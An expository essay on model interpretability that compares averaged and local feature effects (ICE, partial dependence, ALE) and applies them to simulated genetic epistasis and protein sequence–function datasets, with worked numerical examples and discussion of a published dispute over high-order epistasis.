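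An ICE plot doesn't show which variable is responsible for the interaction, because it has one input on its horizontal axis and each curve combines the influence of all the others. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022) add in *REPID* that the curves don't measure the strength of the interaction either. In the sign-changing example, a scientist would see one bundle of rising lines and one of falling lines, with no indication that x₃ separates them.

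The usual remedy is to colour the curves by a second variable. Goldstein and colleagues did this for the depression model and found that married patients generally had better predicted outcomes with therapy, and unmarried patients with the drug. They also trained a small neural network to predict the quality ratings of 5,000 Portuguese white wines. On average, the predicted rating rose with pH. Colouring the curves by alcohol content showed that it rose for strong wines but fell for many weak ones.

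Colouring works if the scientist tries the right variable and if one variable is enough. One variable is not enough for the function x₁x₂x₃, whose slope in x₁ is x₂x₃. If the inputs are independent and symmetric around zero, colouring by the sign of x₂ or of x₃ leaves the same mixture of rising and falling lines in both colours. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, suggest a partial dependence plot for two inputs, which would show the sign change in the earlier example if the scientist plotted x₁ and x₃ together. But every such plot is flat for x₁x₂x₃, because the third input averages to zero. With 11 inputs, there are also 55 pairs to check.

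A flexible model may also produce uneven curves from noise. Goldstein and colleagues therefore propose a visual test. They generate 19 artificial datasets in which the variable has no interactions, refit the model to each, and hide the real ICE plot among the resulting plots. If a viewer can pick out the real one, the result is significant at the 5% level. The plot for the depression treatments stood out clearly, but the one for pH in wine stood out much less, and they call the evidence for that interaction modest.

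### Whether averages mislead

The case against averages has five steps.

1. A global effect is an average of local effects. This is true by construction.
2. If an input interacts with others, its local effects differ. This follows from the definition of an interaction.
3. An average of different effects may resemble none of them. In the sign-changing formula, the mean slope is 0 and no input has a slope anywhere near 0.
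4. People read the average as a description of individual inputs. This error is aggregation bias.
5. Flexible models usually contain interactions, so the error is common.

Scholbeck and colleagues conclude from this that one should not summarise the effects of a nonlinear model in a single number. They would instead compute separate averages for different parts of the input space.

The first three steps are mathematical and hard to dispute. The fourth is a claim about readers, which Molnar and colleagues and Herbinger and colleagues support with examples of misleading plots. The fifth needs a qualification, because a model's strong interactions may involve only a few of its inputs. Herbinger and colleagues tested for this by comparing how much each input's effects varied across cases with how much they varied in models trained on shuffled outcomes. All five inputs of the COMPAS model passed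 the threshold for an interaction, but only two of 10 did in the bike-rental model and 12 of 57 in a spam filter. By this test, the average curves for most inputs of the last two models describe individual cases reasonably well.

Averages can still be useful when heterogeneity is high, because some questions are about populations. In *Incremental Causal Effects*, Rothenhäusler and Yu (2019) give the example of a government that wants to know how a slight tax increase for everyone would change private spending. They show that, under certain assumptions, the average slope is the right quantity to estimate. The total change in spending depends on the average response, even if some people would respond strongly and others hardly at all.

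The yield function shows that this defence fails when the agronomist can treat each plot differently. Suppose there are 100 plots and one irrigation valve that adds 0.1 units of water to each. The expected gain in total predicted yield is 100 × 0.1 × 1 = 10, and the only thing the agronomist needs to know about the slopes to calculate it is their mean. If each plot has its own valve, the agronomist can water only the plots where the slope is positive. The expected gain is then about 14, with 31% less water, but the agronomist can't tell from the mean slope which plots to water. Likewise, the flat average in the depression model would be useful to a health service that had to offer everyone the same treatment, but not to a doctor who can choose for each patient.

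Averages also describe individuals well when they are alike. According to *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023), the averaged effects of a trained model approach the coefficients of a linear regression when the effects are linear. *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model* (2022) proves that in boosted trees, the SHAP dependence plot of an input without interactions is its partial dependence curve shifted up or down, so the choice between the two plots matters little for such inputs.

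A flat average curve can come from an irrelevant input or from two large effects that cancel. The average doesn't show which, so it makes sense to report a measure of spread next to it. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) uses the typical distance between an individual effect and the average effect, in units of the output. For centred ICE curves of x₁ in the sign-changing formula, this measure is 1.73. That is close to the standard deviation of the whole output without noise, 1.83, which shows that x₁ has large effects despite its flat average curve.

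The acceptable spread depends on the use. If the slopes follow a bell curve and their mean is twice their standard deviation, about 2% of inputs have an effect with the opposite sign from the average. If the two are equal, 16% do, and for water in the yield function the figure is 31%. These percentages don't show whether there are rare, extreme cases. Suppose the slope is 1 on 99% of plots and −4 on the rest. The mean is 0.95, almost twice the standard deviation of 0.5, but a bell curve with those values would practically never produce a slope of −4.

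## Can the mean and spread of local effects recover known interactions?

Simulated data can be used to test this because the true effects are known. Arcadia Science's *A quantitative-genetic decomposition of a neural network* (2025) describes such an experiment in genetics, where interactions are called epistasis, meaning that the effect of one mutation depends on which others are present.

The simulated population has 10,000 individuals, each with a single copy of its genome (they are haploid). The genome has 64 relevant positions (loci), and each locus holds one of two variants (alleles), coded −1 and 1. Every locus interacts with exactly one other, which makes 32 interacting pairs. The value of a trait is

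P = Σ βᵢxᵢ + Σ βᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

with one term in the first sum for each locus and one term in the second for each pair. The coefficient βᵢ is the additive effect of locus i, and βᵢⱼ is the strength of its interaction with its partner j. Gaynor, in *Traits in AlphaSimR*, a guide to the simulation software, explains that limiting interactions to pairs keeps the calculation manageable when there are very many loci.

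Each individual has five traits. Additive effects account for all of the genetic variance in the first trait but only 12% in the last. The researchers otherwise made the problem as easy as they could, with no environmental noise, equally common alleles and no correlation between loci.

The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units on 85% of the individuals and tested it on the other 1,500. Its R² was 0.997 on the fully additive trait and 0.970 on the most epistatic one. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers also used the test individuals to decide when to stop training. An additive model could reach only about 0.12 on the most epistatic trait, so the network had clearly learned interactions that its slopes might reveal.

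### Equivalent linear mapping

The method, called equivalent linear mapping, uses the network's Jacobian at each individual's genotype as the coefficients of a linear model for that individual. These coefficients reproduce the prediction exactly if the network has no bias terms, so the researchers left them out and found that this made almost no difference to accuracy.

Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, explain why this works. They write the output of any ReLU network at an input x as

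f(x) = Aₓx + bₓ

where Aₓ is the Jacobian at x and bₓ is the combined contribution of the bias terms. Without bias terms, bₓ is zero and only the Jacobian times the input remains.

A single unit, ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), outputs 1.5 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5. Its slopes are 2 and −1, and multiplying each input by its slope and adding the results also gives 1.5. If the unit had a bias of 1, its output would be 2.5 but its slopes would be the same, so the sum would be too low by 1. Arcadia Science's network uses leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative numbers by 0.01 instead of replacing them with zero. The argument still holds, because each unit multiplies its input by a constant that depends only on the input's sign.

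An exact match shows that the code works, but it isn't evidence that the slopes are right, because an untrained network with random weights would match just as well.

Golden's *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* extends the method to networks with other kinds of nonlinearity by freezing the nonlinear parts at their values for one input before computing the Jacobian. This reproduces a language model's output with a relative error below 10⁻¹³, but only at that input. The frozen Jacobian doesn't describe how the output changes with the input, so its entries are not local effects. Arcadia Science's network doesn't require freezing, so its coefficients are ordinary slopes.

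### From slopes to genetic effects

If the network has learned the formula for P, its slope with respect to locus i should be βᵢ + βᵢⱼxⱼ. Suppose that βᵢ = 0.3, βⱼ = −0.1 and βᵢⱼ = 0.2. The four possible combinations of alleles then have these slopes:

| xᵢ | xⱼ | Slope for locus i | Slope for locus j |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.1 | −0.3 |

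Averaging over the population gives

mean slope = βᵢ + βᵢⱼ × (mean of xⱼ)

When both alleles are equally common, the mean of xⱼ is 0, so the mean slope is the additive effect βᵢ. In the example, half the individuals have a slope of 0.5 and half have 0.1, so the mean slope is 0.3.

The additive effect is the same for everyone, so only the interaction makes the slope vary:

variance of slope = βᵢⱼ² × (variance of xⱼ)

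When the alleles are equally common, the variance of xⱼ is 1, so only the squared interaction remains. In the example, this is 0.2² = 0.04.

The variance shows that locus i interacts with something, but not which locus or in which direction. To find the partner, the researchers group individuals by their alleles at a pair of loci and average the slopes within each of the four groups. In the example, the slope for locus i is 0.4 higher when xⱼ is 1 than when it is −1, and βᵢⱼ is half that difference. Grouping by an unrelated locus would not change the average slope. The slopes for locus j give a second estimate of the same interaction, and the researchers average the two.

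### How well it worked

The mean slopes matched the additive effects almost one to one for all five traits. The researchers point out that a linear model could have found these effects too.

The variances rose with the square of the true interaction, as predicted, but with a coefficient of about 0.8 instead of 1. The researchers then estimated the interaction for all 2,016 possible pairs of loci, most of which don't interact. The estimates followed the true values very closely, but those for the real interactions were about 86% of their true strength.

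The variances could save a lot of work in a larger study. A scientist could calculate one variance per locus, then test for interactions only between loci whose slopes vary a lot. Narrowing 1,000 loci to 50 would reduce the number of pairs from 499,500 to 1,225.

The two shortfalls don't quite agree, since the square of 0.86 is 0.74, not 0.8. The researchers suggest that the variance also includes small spurious interactions with other loci. They suspect that the shortfall comes from weight decay, a training penalty that keeps a network's weights small. They used a strong penalty because it slightly improved the predictions and reduced the spurious interactions. They guess that interactions need more neurons than additive effects do and therefore shrink more.

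The missing bias terms may be another cause. Mohan and colleagues prove that doubling every input to a ReLU network without bias terms doubles its output. Additive effects also double, but a product such as xᵢxⱼ quadruples. This mismatch needn't affect the predictions, because alleles are always −1 or 1, but it does affect the slopes.

The effect is largest in a trait with only two loci, P = x₁x₂. As with the yield formula, a bias-free network can't match both slopes, because when both alleles are 1 its slopes must add up to 1, while the formula's add up to 2. Similar constraints apply to the other three genotypes. Even if such a network predicts perfectly, the method's estimate is exactly half the true interaction. With 64 loci the estimate can be closer to the truth, because small variations in the other 62 slopes can make up the difference.

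Both explanations would leave the additive effects nearly intact and make the interactions look too weak. To tell them apart, one could switch the alleles at two loci and calculate the interaction from the network's outputs for the four combinations, without using slopes. Getting the full interaction would mean that the network had learned it correctly and the error came from the slopes, while getting 86% would mean that the network itself had underestimated it.

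### Adding environmental noise

Real traits also depend on the environment, so the researchers repeated the experiment with random noise that made up 75% of each trait's variance. With this much noise, no model could be expected to exceed an R² of about 0.25.

| Trait | Additive share of genetic variance | Test R² without noise | Test R² with noise | Best possible additive R² with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
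| 1 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.209 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.787 | 0.988 | 0.154 | 0.197 |
| 3 | 0.505 | 0.982 | 0.119 | 0.126 |
| 4 | 0.403 | 0.975 | 0.103 | 0.101 |
| 5 | 0.122 | 0.970 | 0.051 | 0.030 |

The mean slopes still followed the additive effects, but at only about 0.45 times their size, which the researchers again attribute to regularisation (penalties such as weight decay). Most of this shortfall comes from a scaling error in the comparison. When the researchers added the noise, they rescaled the traits to keep their total variance at 1, which halved every genetic effect. Their published code compares the new slopes with the original effects, so the expected ratio is 0.5, and 0.45 is only 10% below it. The first row of the table supports this. If the network had reduced the halved additive effects to 45% of their size, its R² on the first trait could have been at most about 0.17, but it was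 0.21.

The variances became much less reliable. The pairwise estimates were less affected, since the noise mostly added spurious interactions and left the ranking of the real ones intact. On the second trait, the network's pairwise estimates still followed the true interactions, even though it predicted less well than the best additive model could, which would normally suggest that it had learned no epistasis.

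To remove the spurious interactions, the researchers trained 25 networks and averaged the estimates, which worked very well. But their code generates new environmental noise for each network. This is like measuring every individual 25 times and averaging the results, which would reduce the noise from 75% of the variance to about 11%. A scientist with one measurement per individual could only retrain on the same noisy data, which wouldn't remove spurious interactions caused by the noise.

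### Unequal alleles and several partners

Arcadia Science expects the method to be broadly applicable to genetic data. It suspects that many of the experiment's ideal conditions can be relaxed or worked around, but it tested only noise. The formulas show what to expect when some of the others are relaxed.

Suppose that 90% of individuals carry allele 1 at locus j. The mean of xⱼ is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and its variance is 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36. In the earlier example:

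mean slope = 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.46
variance of slope = 0.36 × 0.2² = 0.0144

The slopes at each genotype are the same as before, but 90% of individuals now have a slope of 0.5 and 10% have a slope of 0.1. Someone who still assumed equal frequencies would read the mean and spread of these slopes as an additive effect of 0.46 instead of 0.3 and an interaction of 0.12 instead of 0.2. The researchers note that the mean slope matches a standard genetic definition of an allele's average effect, which can include part of an interaction, so whether 0.46 is wrong depends on the definition of epistasis.

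Knowing the allele frequency at locus j would be enough to correct both numbers. But the variance is most useful for screening loci before their partners are known, when this correction isn't possible.

Sorting by pairs of alleles still gives the right answer, because the slopes still differ by 0.4. But some groups become very small. If both loci have a 90% allele, only 1% of individuals carry both rare ones, or about 15 of the 1,500 test individuals. The network also has less to learn from, since the interaction then contributes only 13% as much variance to the trait as it would with equal frequencies. Populations bred from two inbred parents avoid this problem because, according to Gaynor, their alleles should be equally common where the parents differ, without selection.

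A locus can also interact with several others. If those loci are independent and their alleles are equally common, the variance of the slope is the sum of the squared interactions. A variance of 0.04 could therefore come from one interaction of 0.2 or four of 0.1, and sorting by pairs would distinguish these cases.

Sorting by pairs fails for a three-way interaction such as x₁x₂x₃. The slope for the first locus is x₂x₃, which has a variance of 1. To find that locus's partners, the method averages the slope within groups defined by the first locus and one other, and all of these averages are zero. The method would correctly flag all three loci from the variance but find no partners for any of them. The simulation couldn't reveal this weakness because all of its interactions were between two loci.

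### How much data a network needs to learn epistasis

The slopes can reveal only interactions that the network has learned. *Epistasis and deep learning in quantitative genetics* (Arcadia Science, 2025) varied the number of simulated individuals from 1,000 to 1,000,000 and the number of loci from 16 to 6,326. Its networks began to learn epistasis when the number of individuals reached about 20% of the number of possible pairs of loci, and learned most of it only when individuals outnumbered pairs.

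The experiment with 64 loci had about five individuals for every possible pair of loci, well above this threshold. With 1,000 loci, a network would need about 100,000 individuals to start learning epistasis and about 500,000 to learn most of it. The researchers say these estimates are almost certainly too low for real data, which have noise, measurement error and more complicated genetic structure.

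When trained on too little data, the networks predicted about as well as a linear model. The slopes of such a network would hardly vary between individuals, so a scientist could easily conclude that there are no interactions when the network only had too little data to learn them.

Irrelevant loci make the problem worse. With 10,000 individuals and 100 loci that affected the trait, the network learned the interactions well. When the researchers added 650 loci with no effect, it did no better than a linear model. They recovered some of the lost performance by first fitting a linear model and keeping only the loci with the largest weights. This filter would probably discard a locus that acts only through interactions, because such a locus has no additive effect.

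### Correlated loci

In real genomes, neighbouring loci tend to be inherited together, so their alleles are correlated, which geneticists call linkage disequilibrium. This correlation can make a locus with no effect on the trait appear to interact with another. Suppose locus k has no effect, but its alleles have a correlation of 0.9 with those of locus j. Even if the network has learned the right formula, sorting the slopes for locus i by the alleles at locus k gives an apparent interaction of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The slopes for locus k give zero. The disagreement between these two estimates would be a useful warning, but the method averages them and reports 0.09.

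The network may also learn an interaction that doesn't exist. This can happen when the locus that affects the trait is missing from the data and two measured loci together predict its allele better than either does alone. *Performance of deep-learning-based approaches to improve polygenic scores* (Kelemen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the real genotypes of 125,000 people and simulated traits, comparing ordinary networks with linear ones, which cannot represent interactions. The nonlinear networks did better even on purely additive traits, which have no epistasis. Their advantage was 1.6% when some of the causal loci were missing and 3.7% when none were, the latter probably because they used correlated neighbours to estimate the additive effects more accurately. Weighting each locus by a coefficient that accounted for the correlations reduced the 1.6% advantage to 0.2%.

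Arcadia Science considers controlled crosses the most promising kind of real data. Their offspring inherit long blocks of DNA intact, so there are far fewer independent loci than measured ones. In one such dataset, with 100,000 yeast strains and about 1,500 measured loci, deep networks have consistently outperformed linear regression. Averaging over neighbouring loci could reduce the number of inputs further, but the researchers warn that it may blur the alleles, and errors at both loci affect an interaction.

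A network may not have learned any interactions at all, which is also worth checking. DeWitt Lab's *Additivity is all you need?* (2026) examined MULTI-evolve, a system from the Arc Institute that designs proteins with several mutations. The Arc Institute presented its neural network as learning epistasis, or interactions between mutations, but the original paper didn't compare it with an additive model. DeWitt Lab fitted an additive model to the same training data, and for one enzyme its predictions had a correlation above 0.999 with the network's. Interactions can therefore explain at most about 0.2% of the variance in the network's predictions. The network also did no better than the additive model on held-out data.

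## Which inputs should the average be taken over?

A genetic locus with an additive effect of 0.3 had a mean slope of 0.46 once 90% of individuals carried the same allele at its partner locus, although the formula for the trait had not changed. The yield function f(w, n) = w + n + 2wn behaves in the same way. Its mean slope for water is 1 on a farm where nitrogen averages 0, 3 on a farm where it averages 1, and −0.4 on a farm where it averages −0.7. Each number is a correct global effect of water for the same network, averaged over a different farm's inputs.

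A global effect is therefore incomplete without its background distribution, which is the set of inputs averaged over and the weight given to each. The background could be the training data, the farms that will use the model, every possible combination of input values, or a single reference plot of land.

### Correlated inputs and extrapolation

Suppose wetter plots also tend to be better fertilised, with water and nitrogen following bell curves that have a correlation of 0.9. The partial dependence curve at w = 2 then averages over some artificial plots with w = 2 and n = −2. Among real plots with that much water, nitrogen averages 1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.44, so this combination practically never occurs. The network had no training data there, so its prediction is an extrapolation.

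A small network shows how much damage this can do:

f = x₁ + x₂ + 10 ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.5)

Suppose that x₂ is evenly spread between 0 and 1 and that x₁ never differs from it by more than 0.1. The ReLU term is then zero for every input that occurs, so it doesn't affect any prediction on the training or test data. But the partial dependence curve for x₁ also averages over combinations that never occur, such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where the term equals 5. The curve rises by 2.25 between x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 1, and 1.25 of that comes from these combinations.

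One could instead average the predictions for real inputs that have a given value of x₁. This avoids impossible inputs but mixes up the effects of correlated variables, as when x₁ + x₂ appeared to have a main effect of 1.3x₁. Even a variable that the model ignores can get a sloping curve.

*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (2016) proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) as an alternative to partial dependence. For water, the calculation has four steps:

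1. Divide the range of water levels into narrow intervals.
2. For each plot in an interval, subtract the model's prediction at the interval's lower edge from its prediction at the upper edge, keeping the plot's own nitrogen level.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the driest interval to the wettest, and shift the curve so that it averages zero over the data.

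With ever narrower intervals, this becomes

ALE(w) = ∫ E[∂f/∂w | water = z] dz − constant

where the integral runs from the lowest water level up to w. Each plot moves only within its own interval, so the model never has to predict far from real data. And because the method averages changes in the prediction, not predictions themselves, an input that the model ignores gets a flat curve.

For the yield function with a correlation of 0.9, the three kinds of average give very different curves:

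| What the agronomist averages | Curve for water | Slope at w = −1 | Slope at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions for all plots, reset to the same water (partial dependence) | w | 1 | 1 |
| Predictions for plots that have this much water | 1.9w + 1.8w² | −1.7 | 5.5 |
| Local effects on plots that have this much water (ALE) | w + 0.9w² − 0.9 | −0.8 | 2.8 |

The ALE slope of 2.8 is the average local effect of water on real plots with w = 1, where nitrogen averages 0.9. The slope of 5.5 also includes the benefit of the extra nitrogen that wetter plots tend to have.

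ALE also needs fewer model evaluations. With 10,000 plots and 40 points on the curve, partial dependence needs 400,000 evaluations and ALE needs 20,000. For a surface showing two inputs together, partial dependence needs 16 million and ALE needs 40,000.

An ALE curve can mislead someone who reads it as a forecast for one plot. Between w = −1 and w = 1 the curve rises by 2, but the same change would raise the predicted yield by 5.6 on a plot with n = 0.9 and lower it by 1.6 on a plot with n = −0.9. The effect of water on each plot is a straight line, but the curve bends because its left end describes poor plots and its right end rich ones. Opposite effects can also cancel in ALE. In the earlier formula where the slope in x₁ was 3 or −3 depending on x₃, the inputs were independent, so the ALE curve for x₁ is as flat as the partial dependence curve.

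### One reference sequence or all of them

Geneticists have debated in unusual detail which backgrounds to average over, partly because they can list every possible input. A protein with n variable sites and two options at each has 2ⁿ versions, and for small n a laboratory can measure them all. The definitions below apply to both measurements and a network's predictions.

Take three sites, each either original (0) or mutated (1), and suppose that the output is 1 for the triple mutant and 0 for the other seven genotypes. The interaction between sites 1 and 2 is the output with both mutations, minus the two outputs with one mutation, plus the output with neither:

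site 3 original: 0 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0
site 3 mutated: 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1
average: ½

Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan (2015), in *The context-dependence of mutations*, compare three definitions of epistasis. Biochemists usually measure it relative to one reference sequence, often the natural or "wild-type" one. Background-averaged epistasis is the mean over all combinations of mutations at the other sites. Evolutionary biologists often use regression instead, fitting single effects and interactions up to some order and leaving out the rest. In the three-site example, the definitions disagree even about the sign of a single mutation's effect:

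| Term | Relative to the original sequence | Averaged over backgrounds | Regression up to pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each single mutation | 0 | ¼ | −¼ |
| Each pair | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| All three | 1 | 1 | Left out |

The regression's −¼ is not the effect of a mutation on any real genotype, because least squares is approximating a three-way interaction with only single and pair terms. The best fit is off by ⅛ on each of the eight outputs.

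Poelwijk and colleagues show that all three definitions are versions of the Walsh–Hadamard transform, which adds and subtracts the 2ⁿ outputs according to a fixed table of signs. To get the averaged interaction between sites 1 and 2, the full transform adds the outputs of the four genotypes in which the two sites match, subtracts those of the four in which they differ, and divides by two, the number of possible backgrounds. The reference-based definition uses only the four genotypes in which site 3 is original. Regression removes the highest-order terms and expresses the rest relative to the reference. Reference-based and averaged terms contain the same information, since either set can reproduce all eight outputs, but a regression that stops at pairs loses some of it.

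Their real example is a PDZ domain, a protein module that binds the tail of another protein. Two of the mutations, G330T and H372A, are in the domain, and the third, T-2F, is in the peptide it binds (the ligand). The output is the free energy of binding in kcal/mol, where a positive change means weaker binding. Their eight measurements give these effects for H372A:

| Other mutations present | Effect of H372A |
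|---|---|
| None | 2.05 |
| G330T | 1.34 |
| T-2F | −1.71 |
| Both | −0.75 |
| Average | 0.23 |

H372A weakens binding to the original ligand and strengthens binding to the mutated one. The interaction between G330T and T-2F also depends on the background. It is −2.33 in the original protein, about −0.7 when H372A is present, and −1.50 on average.

Poelwijk and colleagues regard the small average for H372A as the more informative number, because the mutation's effect on affinity depends on the ligand and is not general. But an average of 0.23 alone, like a flat average curve, doesn't distinguish H372A from a mutation that does nothing.

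They generally prefer averages because these describe what is likely to carry over from one protein to its relatives. They would rather average over a representative set of functional sequences than over every possible sequence, because a typical protein domain has about 150 positions and most combinations of mutations would probably break the protein. Averages over broken proteins are a poor guide to natural ones, much as averages over very wet plots with hardly any nitrogen are a poor guide to real farms. However, they have no general way to find a representative set.

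Poelwijk and Ranganathan (2017) show in *The relation between alignment covariance and background-averaged epistasis* that if the output is 1 for a functional sequence and 0 for any other, counts of the functional sequences are enough to compute the averages, because nonfunctional sequences add nothing to the sums. They tested this on 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein, of which 2,984 were functional. The single and pair terms computed from the counts agreed with those from the full measurements with an R² of 0.86. This method needs fewer measurements, but it still averages over all 8,192 variants, so the background is the same.

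The counts can also show epistasis between mutations that occur independently in functional sequences. Suppose that out of 100 functional sequences, 81 have both mutations, 9 have only the first, 9 have only the second and 1 has neither. The covariance is zero, but the epistasis is 81 − 9 − 9 + 1 = 64. As with the bacterial counts earlier, the interaction is due to the scale and would disappear if one used the logarithms of the counts.

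### Twenty protein datasets

If interactions among three or more sites are common, a scientist can't summarise a protein by listing the effects of single sites and pairs. Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024), in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, tested whether such interactions are common in 20 datasets covering antibodies, enzymes, fluorescent proteins and several other kinds of protein. For each dataset, experimenters had varied 3 to 16 sites and measured at least 40% of the possible combinations, which numbered from 32 to 160,000.

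Reference-free analysis is the functional ANOVA described earlier, with every possible sequence weighted equally. An amino acid's effect is the average output over all sequences that contain it, minus the average output over all sequences.

They also fit a global nonlinearity. The effects add up to a hidden score s, and an S-shaped curve turns the score into the measured output y:

y = L + (U − L) / (1 + e^(−s))

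L and U are the lowest and highest outputs that the protein can produce or the experiment can detect. Suppose L = 0, U = 1, the original protein has a score of −6, and each of two mutations adds 3. The output is 0.002 without mutations, 0.05 with one and 0.5 with both. The second mutation appears to have ten times the effect of the first, although both add the same amount to the score.

The curve greatly reduces the need for interactions. These are the median R² values on sequences that Park and colleagues left out when fitting:

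| Effects included | Without the curve | With the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Single amino acids | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Also pairs | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Also triples | 0.95 | 0.98 |

With the curve, single and pair effects gave an R² of at least 0.92 in every dataset. Predictions were off by more than a fifth of the output's range for at most 2% of the sequences in any dataset, and some of those misses could be measurement error. Reference-based models did much worse. When Park and colleagues calculated effects from sequences with up to three mutations and used them to predict the outputs of sequences with more, the median R² was below 0.2.

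Averaging over many backgrounds helps partly because much of the measurement noise cancels. A three-way term relative to one sequence adds and subtracts eight measurements, so its error is almost three times that of one measurement.

The largest improvement was for an antibody tested against influenza B, where single effects explained 1% of the variance without the curve and 97% with it. But 99.9% of the 65,536 variants were at the lower limit of detection, so only about 65 provided much information about the size of the effects. Park and colleagues estimate that about 16,000 random variants would have to be measured to predict the others well, even though ten single effects account for 90% of the variance. For another antibody dataset of the same size, with almost no variants at the limits, 99 measurements would be enough.

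Park and colleagues expect their result to hold for proteins in general, but point out that most of these experiments kept the rest of the protein constant. Mutations that change a protein's overall shape could produce more high-order epistasis than appears in these datasets.

### What the dispute is about

In *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024) objected to a preprint of this work. They had helped produce several of the datasets and reported high-order epistasis in some of them. Park and colleagues replied in *Response to "Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple"*. Some of the disagreement is mathematical, and the three-site example settles much of that part.

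Dupic and colleagues point out that most of the original studies used regression, which averages over many sequences, rather than single measurements relative to a reference sequence. For sites with two options, the reference-based formula codes the options as 0 and 1, and the reference-free formula codes them as −1 and 1. Replacing x by 2x − 1 turns one formula into the other, so ordinary least squares makes the same predictions with either, however noisy or incomplete the data. The original studies' predictions were therefore no less robust than those of the reference-free formula.

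The reply accepts that the predictions are the same, but correctly says that the regression coefficients misrepresent the true reference-based effects. In the PDZ data, a regression with terms up to pairs estimates H372A's effect on the original protein as 1.63, but the measured effect is 2.05. Both sides recognise limits to the equivalence. Dupic and colleagues didn't examine sites with more than two options, and they note that the equivalence can fail when a regression penalises large coefficients, as the published version of Park and colleagues' analysis does.

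Disagreement about whether high-order epistasis matters comes partly from measuring effects against different baselines. Relative to the original sequence, the three-site example consists entirely of a three-way interaction. Averaged over all eight genotypes, single effects account for 43% of the variance, pairs for 43% and the three-way interaction for only 14%. Both descriptions fit the eight values exactly.

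Dupic and colleagues found that a model with interactions among up to five sites best predicted the same antibody's binding to another influenza strain. Some of the five-way terms reached 0.5, and the team put their error at about 0.005. Counting all 32 measurements that enter such a term in each background raises the error to about 0.03, which is still small compared with 0.5. The reply argues that regression inflates these terms. But Poelwijk and colleagues showed that in a complete dataset, the highest-order terms of a regression equal the background averages, so a value of 0.5 can be real.

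It can also be nearly irrelevant to prediction. A five-way interaction combines 32 outputs, so a term of 0.5 changes each predicted output by only 0.5/32, or about 0.016. (In the three-site example, leaving out a three-way interaction of 1 changed each prediction by ⅛ for the same reason.) Someone predicting the binding of a random variant could ignore such a term. Many such terms together might still matter to a biologist who wants to know which sequence of single mutations evolution could have followed, since a small change can decide whether a mutation is beneficial.

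Whether the S-shaped curve belongs in the model is an empirical question. In many of the datasets the output is a free energy of binding, and Dupic and colleagues see no biochemical reason for it to be a curved function of something else. They simulated a protein with 12 sites, four pair interactions and no curve. When they fitted a model with only single effects, the results showed a bend that one could easily mistake for a measurement limit. In their antibody data, the variants that clustered at low or high affinity often shared specific mutations, which suggests that fitting a curve could hide real interactions.

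Park and colleagues reply that limited range affects even free energies, because an instrument has to measure them. In their own simulations, when the true effects were all three-way interactions followed by a curve, their method found no single or pair effects. When there was no curve, fitting one made no difference. These simulations show that the method can separate a curve from interactions when it fits both together, but they can't show which of the two a particular antibody has. Dupic and colleagues recommend measuring the instrument's response directly where possible, which would be better evidence than another fit to the same data.

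They also object to the name "reference-free", because the effects depend on which sites the experiment varies. This objection is mathematically correct. If the experimenter in the three-site example never mutates site 3, the average interaction between sites 1 and 2 falls from ½ to 0. Choosing the sites for a library and weighting all its sequences equally are both ways of choosing a background distribution.

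### Choosing the background deliberately

More recent work treats the background as a setting that the scientist can change after fitting a model. *Gaugefixer* (Martí-Gómez, McCandlish and Kinney, 2026) gives a minimal example in which a sequence has one position, either A or B, and the outputs are 0 and 2. A model with a constant, an effect of A and an effect of B has three parameters for two outputs, so many sets of parameter values give the same predictions. Choosing one set is called fixing the gauge, a term from physics.

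The rule from functional ANOVA settles the choice: the effects at each position must average zero over a chosen background. The constant is then the average output over that background:

| Background | Constant | Effect of A | Effect of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| A and B equally common | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 90% B | 1.8 | −1.8 | 0.2 |

*Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships* (Posfai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends this rule to interactions of any order. A background with only one sequence gives the reference-based effects, and a background with all sequences equally common gives the reference-free ones. A scientist can also choose a background between these extremes, with any mixture of characters at each position.

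One study compared averages over different sets of sequences for GB1, a small protein domain that binds antibodies. It fitted one model with single and pair effects to measurements of nearly all 160,000 combinations of amino acids at four positions, then rewrote the model for four backgrounds: all sequences, and three regions that contain the strongest binders. Changing position 54 to glycine had little average effect in the region with glycine at position 41, but it was harmful in the region with alanine at position 54 and either cysteine or alanine at position 41.

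Posfai and colleagues then dropped all the interactions from each version, which left four additive models. In its own region, each regional model matched the full model's predictions far more accurately than the one that used all sequences as its background. The full model had an R² of 0.82 on the measurements. The regional average is therefore more useful for a biologist who wants to modify a protein that already works.

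Martí-Gómez and colleagues made such calculations fast enough for models with millions of parameters. They applied the software to a nine-letter stretch of bacterial RNA that helps a ribosome, the cell's protein-making machine, find the start of a gene. The ribosome recognises the motif AGGAG, which can sit at five positions in the stretch. Only about 0.5% of all possible sequences contain the motif, so an average over all of them would mostly describe sequences without it. The team therefore used five backgrounds, each with the motif at one position and random letters elsewhere. Mutations in the motif nearly always reduced activity, and the pattern of effects was similar at all five positions, though weaker at the two ends.

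The same calculation works for a neural network if one can run it on every possible sequence. That takes 262,144 predictions for nine letters of RNA but about a trillion for 20 letters, where one would have to estimate the averages from random samples.

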